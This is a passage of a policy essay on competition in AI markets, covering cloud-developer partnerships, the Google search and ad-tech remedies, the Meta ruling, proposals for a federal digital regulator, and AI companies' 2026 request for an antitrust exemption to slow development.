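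He argues that critics must compare the partnerships with a realistic alternative. If regulators had stopped Microsoft from investing, fewer independent developers might exist, and Google and Microsoft might do more of the work themselves. OpenAI has become a competitor to Microsoft and reportedly undercut its prices for business customers in 2025. Barnett also counts about 132 Microsoft investments in generative AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025, some of them in OpenAI's actual or potential rivals. These investments look more like hedging than a plan to make one partner dominant, although they also give Microsoft an interest in many companies that might otherwise compete with it.

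The argument about money is convincing for 2019, when OpenAI had little to sell, but weaker for later years. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and in January 2025 it announced the Stargate data centre project with an initial $100 billion. The need for capital also doesn't explain every term in the contracts. An investor can supply money and computers without forbidding the developer to launch a new model first on the developer's own service. Such a clause may protect the investor's return, but it also stops the developer from using its best product to win customers directly.

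Barnett bases much of his case on the claim that OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was not exclusive. His information runs to the end of 2025, when OpenAI could buy computing from others and had licensed its chatbot to Apple. But OpenAI still had to keep its API on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. In April 2026, about a month after his article appeared, the terms came much closer to his description.

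His figures for chatbots support both sides. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75% of the American market, against 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot and almost 6% for Google's Gemini. The large cloud providers had not taken over the market, but it was still highly concentrated, with one company holding 75%.

### Will the concentration last?

Barnett expects leaders in digital markets to lose their positions when a better technology arrives, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone. He adds that Facebook now trails TikTok among some groups of users. In the survey he cites, the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, but the share using Instagram, which the same company owns, rose from 52% to 62%. A company can stay strong while one of its products declines. Similarly, a cloud provider that sells computing to several AI developers could profit whichever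 of them is ahead.

Open-weight models are a better reason to doubt that a few developers can control access to AI. Their developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, so other companies can download the model and run it themselves. At the time of the FTC staff's January 2025 report, none of the five companies' flagship models were open-weight. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only some months behind the leading closed ones. If a closed developer raises its prices or refuses to serve a competitor, an application maker can switch to one of these models at somewhat lower quality. That weakens the closed developer's market power, but the application maker still needs chips and will often rent them from the same few cloud providers.

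Computing may also limit newcomers less than its cost suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing it used. A developer with good ideas might therefore compete without the largest data centre. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. A company also needs more computing as customers use its models more.

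Good algorithms are hard to copy if their owners keep them secret. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this was meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

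Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't make the market more concentrated if its rivals are speeding up at the same rate. But if the companies with the best private models and the most computing power improve fastest, newcomers will fall further behind even if no cloud provider refuses to serve them.

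## Have courts and legislators done what he recommends, and would it work in AI?

American courts have ordered some of the remedies Kimmelman and his co-authors discussed, mostly the milder ones. Congress has not created the digital regulator he has wanted since 2019. Such a regulator might do more than the courts to keep AI markets open, but its supporters have not yet explained how it would set prices for access to computing or keep up with contracts that change every few months.

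### The search remedies

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google's exclusive default contracts were illegal. In his remedies decision of 2 September 2025, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), he barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or its Gemini chatbot app. Google can't withhold its app store from a phone maker that declines to preinstall Gemini, or stop phone makers from offering rival search engines, browsers and AI products. It also can't make payment for one app depend on the phone maker taking another, or on keeping an app in place for more than a year.

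The case was about search, and Mehta had not found that Google broke the law with Gemini. He included the app to stop Google's dominance in search from carrying over into generative AI.

Google must also give qualified competitors some of the data in its web index and some records of how people use its search results, but no advertising data. It must supply them with search results and search ads while they build their own technology, largely on ordinary commercial terms. AI companies can benefit too, according to *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025). By including them, the ruling went further than the 2024 article on defaults that Kimmelman co-wrote, which covered only search engines.

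On most other points Mehta stopped well short of that article's stronger options:

| Measure discussed in the 2024 article | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive default contracts | Ordered, and extended to Gemini |
| Ban on Google competing for defaults at all | Refused |
| Compulsory choice screen | Refused |
| Sharing of search data | Ordered for some data |
| Independent web index, or open access at a regulated price | No separation, but rivals get some index data |
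| Sale of Android | Refused, even as a fallback |

Google can keep paying Apple and others for default placement, as long as the contracts aren't exclusive. Mehta feared that a ban on payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them. Google will probably win many of the defaults anyway, as the 2024 article predicted.

The Justice Department also wanted Google to sell Chrome. Mehta refused because Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints. He also thought a remedy should reflect how much the illegal conduct had contributed to the monopoly, and the contracts were only part of the explanation. Google had built the best search engine, and Microsoft had been slow to adapt to mobile phones.

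### What generative AI changed

No witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta then found the generative AI market "highly competitive", with many new entrants, plenty of capital and constant rivalry over quality. Gemini had no clear technical advantage over other chatbots, so Google did not seem to have turned its search data into a lead in AI.

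His own figures fit that description only in part, because Google was far behind OpenAI but so were all the other companies. OpenAI put its own share of the American market at about 85% in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini and 3% for Anthropic's Claude. In March 2025 ChatGPT handled about 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million.

There was even less evidence that chatbots were weakening Google's search monopoly. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But the AI summaries that Google places above its results had increased its US searches by 1.5% to 2%. In August 2025, Google still had almost 90% of the world's traditional search market, according to Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025).

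Mehta admitted that he was being asked to "gaze into a crystal ball", and he left himself a way to correct a bad forecast. The order lasts six years, a technical committee will help enforce it, and Lima-Strong noted that Mehta is prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if competition does not recover.

### Were the lawsuits too slow?

The search case took almost five years from complaint to remedies, and the appeals continue. Google argues that it only competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states want the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default. They warn that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google jointly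 asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

The FTC lost its case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, outright in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg rejected its claim that Meta had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. He decided that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC had left out of its definition of the market. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, before TikTok existed, and the FTC did not sue until December 2020. A commentary in the Gulf Times concluded that enforcers had acted too late and should take a more preventive approach.

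The Meta case supports Kimmelman's complaint about delay. But if TikTok and YouTube do restrain Meta, the market has partly corrected itself, which he and his co-authors said in 2022 it could not do. The FTC could also have tried to block the purchases when they happened, so merger enforcement is partly to blame, not just the slowness of monopoly cases.

The case over Google's advertising technology moved faster. The government sued in 2023 and won a ruling in April 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies, and the court decided on remedies in September 2026. Google runs the main tool that websites use to sell advertising space and an exchange where advertisers bid for it, and it had illegally tied the two. The government wanted Google to sell both, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026). Judge Leonie Brinkema called a sale "neither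 realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

Brinkema instead ordered interoperability, the remedy Kimmelman has long emphasised. Google's tool for websites must work with rival exchanges as well as it works with Google's own, and must share data with them in real time. If this restores competition, it will be good evidence for Kimmelman's view that access can sometimes achieve what a breakup would. But the order lasts six years, not the 15 the government requested, and it doesn't cover the product that large advertisers use to buy space across many formats. Brinkema also gave some weight to the possibility that AI would disrupt online advertising, though she accepted that AI had affected it less than it had affected search.

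Both judges refused a breakup for reasons other than speed. Mehta thought the law did not justify selling Chrome, and Brinkema thought a sale would be too complicated. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, a former antitrust enforcer, offers another explanation in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026). He says the government lacked engineers who could answer Google's claim that separating its systems was next to impossible. A specialised agency could employ such engineers, but so could the Justice Department.

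Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accuses the judges of cowardice, but he thinks the lawsuits kept Google from making very disruptive acquisitions. That is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows which companies Google would have bought.

Delay even had one advantage in the search case, because Mehta was able to cover Gemini in his order. An order written in 2021 would probably not have covered chatbots.

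### What Congress and the European Union have done

Congress has not passed an equivalent of Europe's Digital Markets Act. Senator Michael Bennet introduced bills in 2022 and 2023 to create a federal commission to oversee digital platforms, but neither became law. The commission would have resembled the agency that Kimmelman, Wheeler and Verveer designed in 2020.

By February 2026, members of Congress had introduced more than 300 AI bills and state legislatures had about 1,200, according to *Governing the AI Transition* (Wheeler, 2026). But the White House paid little attention to competition in the AI framework it sent Congress in March. The Free State Foundation (2026), which favours free markets, complained that the White House did not explicitly recognise the benefits of competition among American companies in any of the framework's seven recommendations.

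The politics may be changing. *Rep. Becca Balint Eyes Top Position on the House Antitrust Subcommittee* (Facundo, 2026) reported in October that Balint, an opponent of monopolies, would seek to chair the subcommittee if Democrats regained control of Congress. Democrats won the midterm elections the following month. A new chair could investigate AI companies and hold hearings, though creating a new regulator would still require support from the Senate and probably President Trump.

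The European Union already has rules set in advance, in the Digital Markets Act, but it wrote them before ChatGPT was released. The act lists cloud computing among the services it can cover, but not generative AI. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether the act should apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, even though they had not met the act's usual thresholds. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services, and to consider whether chatbot makers should have access to Google's search data.

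The European approach let the Commission take up AI without first proving that Google had broken competition law, but regulation, like litigation, can be slow. More than three years after the act became law, the Commission was still deciding how to apply it to AI and cloud computing. ITIF (2026), an American think tank critical of the act, describes a cycle of compliance reports, talks between regulators and platforms, and appeals.

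### The case for rules in advance

Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, have made the fullest recent case for an American regulator. Their *Too little, too late* argues that slow enforcement after the fact can't keep pace with technology markets. Kimmelman shares their general preference for regulation but has not publicly endorsed their proposals on AI.

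They argue that antitrust courts are slow and have little power over a danger that has not yet led to a violation. Mehta's order covering Gemini is an exception, but he could include Gemini only because Google had already broken the law in search, so a cloud provider that has never lost an antitrust case faces no such order.

Baer and Wheeler argue in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that a few companies control the leading models, much of the computing power and the software that connects models to applications. Other developers depend on those companies' permission, which Baer and Wheeler call "innovation by permission". They want an expert federal agency to require fair and non-discriminatory access and enforce it.

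Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, believes that existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp (2026) replies in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* that if enforcement after the fact were enough, it would be hard to explain why building materials and electrical goods have standards set in advance. The comparison is weaker for competition than for safety, because a wiring standard can be based on physical tests, while deciding a fair price for computing takes judgement.

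Price is the main practical problem with equal access. Suppose a cloud provider charges every AI developer, including its own AI division, $10 for an hour of computing. The division's payment stays within the company, while a rival loses $10. The rival may therefore struggle to compete even though everyone is charged the same price. To prevent this, the agency would have to control the price. Baer and Wheeler want to avoid the detailed control that regulators once had over utilities, but their proposal could easily lead back to it.

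Scarcity makes the task harder. If a provider has enough new chips for only one of two developers, the agency must decide whether the chips should go to the first in the queue, the highest bidder or the smaller company. It is much simpler to enforce a ban on exclusive contracts or a rule that a provider can't remove a rival's model from its catalogue without a good reason.

### Ageing rules, captured regulators and lost investment

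Wheeler accepts that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know. They have good reason to worry about this in AI. If the agency designed in 2020 had begun a nine-month consultation on the terms Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to in January 2025, it would have finished just as the companies replaced those terms.

Broad rules last longer. The Sherman Act has been in force since 1890, and a ban on unjust discrimination could survive many changes in technology. But someone must decide what counts as unjust in each case, and companies would challenge those decisions in court, which would bring back some of the delay the agency was meant to avoid.

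The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Kimmelman worked on, is a warning about both concentration and regulators. The old AT&T has largely reassembled itself since the 1982 breakup, and local cable companies have merged into a couple of national ones, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI Transition*. The Federal Communications Commission ended up settling disputes between competing businesses over questions such as fair fees for connecting networks. An agency in that role hears mostly from companies that can afford to send lawyers, which in AI would be the largest developers and cloud providers, though this is not the same as regulatory capture.

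Critics also fear that rules will discourage investment. Howell (2026), in *Ex Ante Digital Regulation*, argues that such laws may increase competition in the short term but reduce innovation in the long term. ICLE's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* draws on Barnett's warning that regulators who intervene early presume large companies' practices are harmful and make the companies prove otherwise. Barnett sees little basis yet for antitrust action in generative AI and would rather strengthen intellectual property rights, so that people who produce high-quality creative work can earn money from its use in AI.

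Baer and Wheeler concede in their 2025 article that old-style regulation hurt investment, but say that a flexible system focused on risks and results would not. That would be hard to achieve. The effect on investment probably depends on the rule. A company has less reason to build a data centre if a regulator may cap its price, but a ban on exclusive contracts still lets it sell all its computing capacity to whoever will pay. Stronger access rights would help rivals more but also increase the risk to investment.

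### The request for an antitrust exemption

In 2026 AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from competition law that would let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Without an exemption, competitors who agree to hold back better products take a legal risk, because such an agreement can harm customers much as price-fixing does. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making one, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September.

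The administration's "moat-digging" charge was that the companies wanted to protect their own positions. Andrew Ferguson, by then chair of the FTC, had also doubted their sincerity in asking for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Some senators were more sympathetic and had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

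Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its terms. If it bound only those companies, smaller developers and Chinese companies could catch up. If it required every developer to pass costly tests, newcomers might never get started. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a slowdown a ruse, but a company can sincerely fear its own technology and still prefer rules that keep competitors out.

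Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though several wanted official guidance. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether the department intends to challenge their plan. One expert doubted that officials could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding in the name of public safety. Another preferred setting rules for AI in advance.

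Kimmelman has no known position on the exemption. The 2020 plan contains a possible alternative, in which companies could help draft a code of conduct and public commissioners would decide whether to adopt it. If the commissioners ordered a slowdown, it would be government regulation, open to public comment and challenge in court, rather than a private agreement among competitors.
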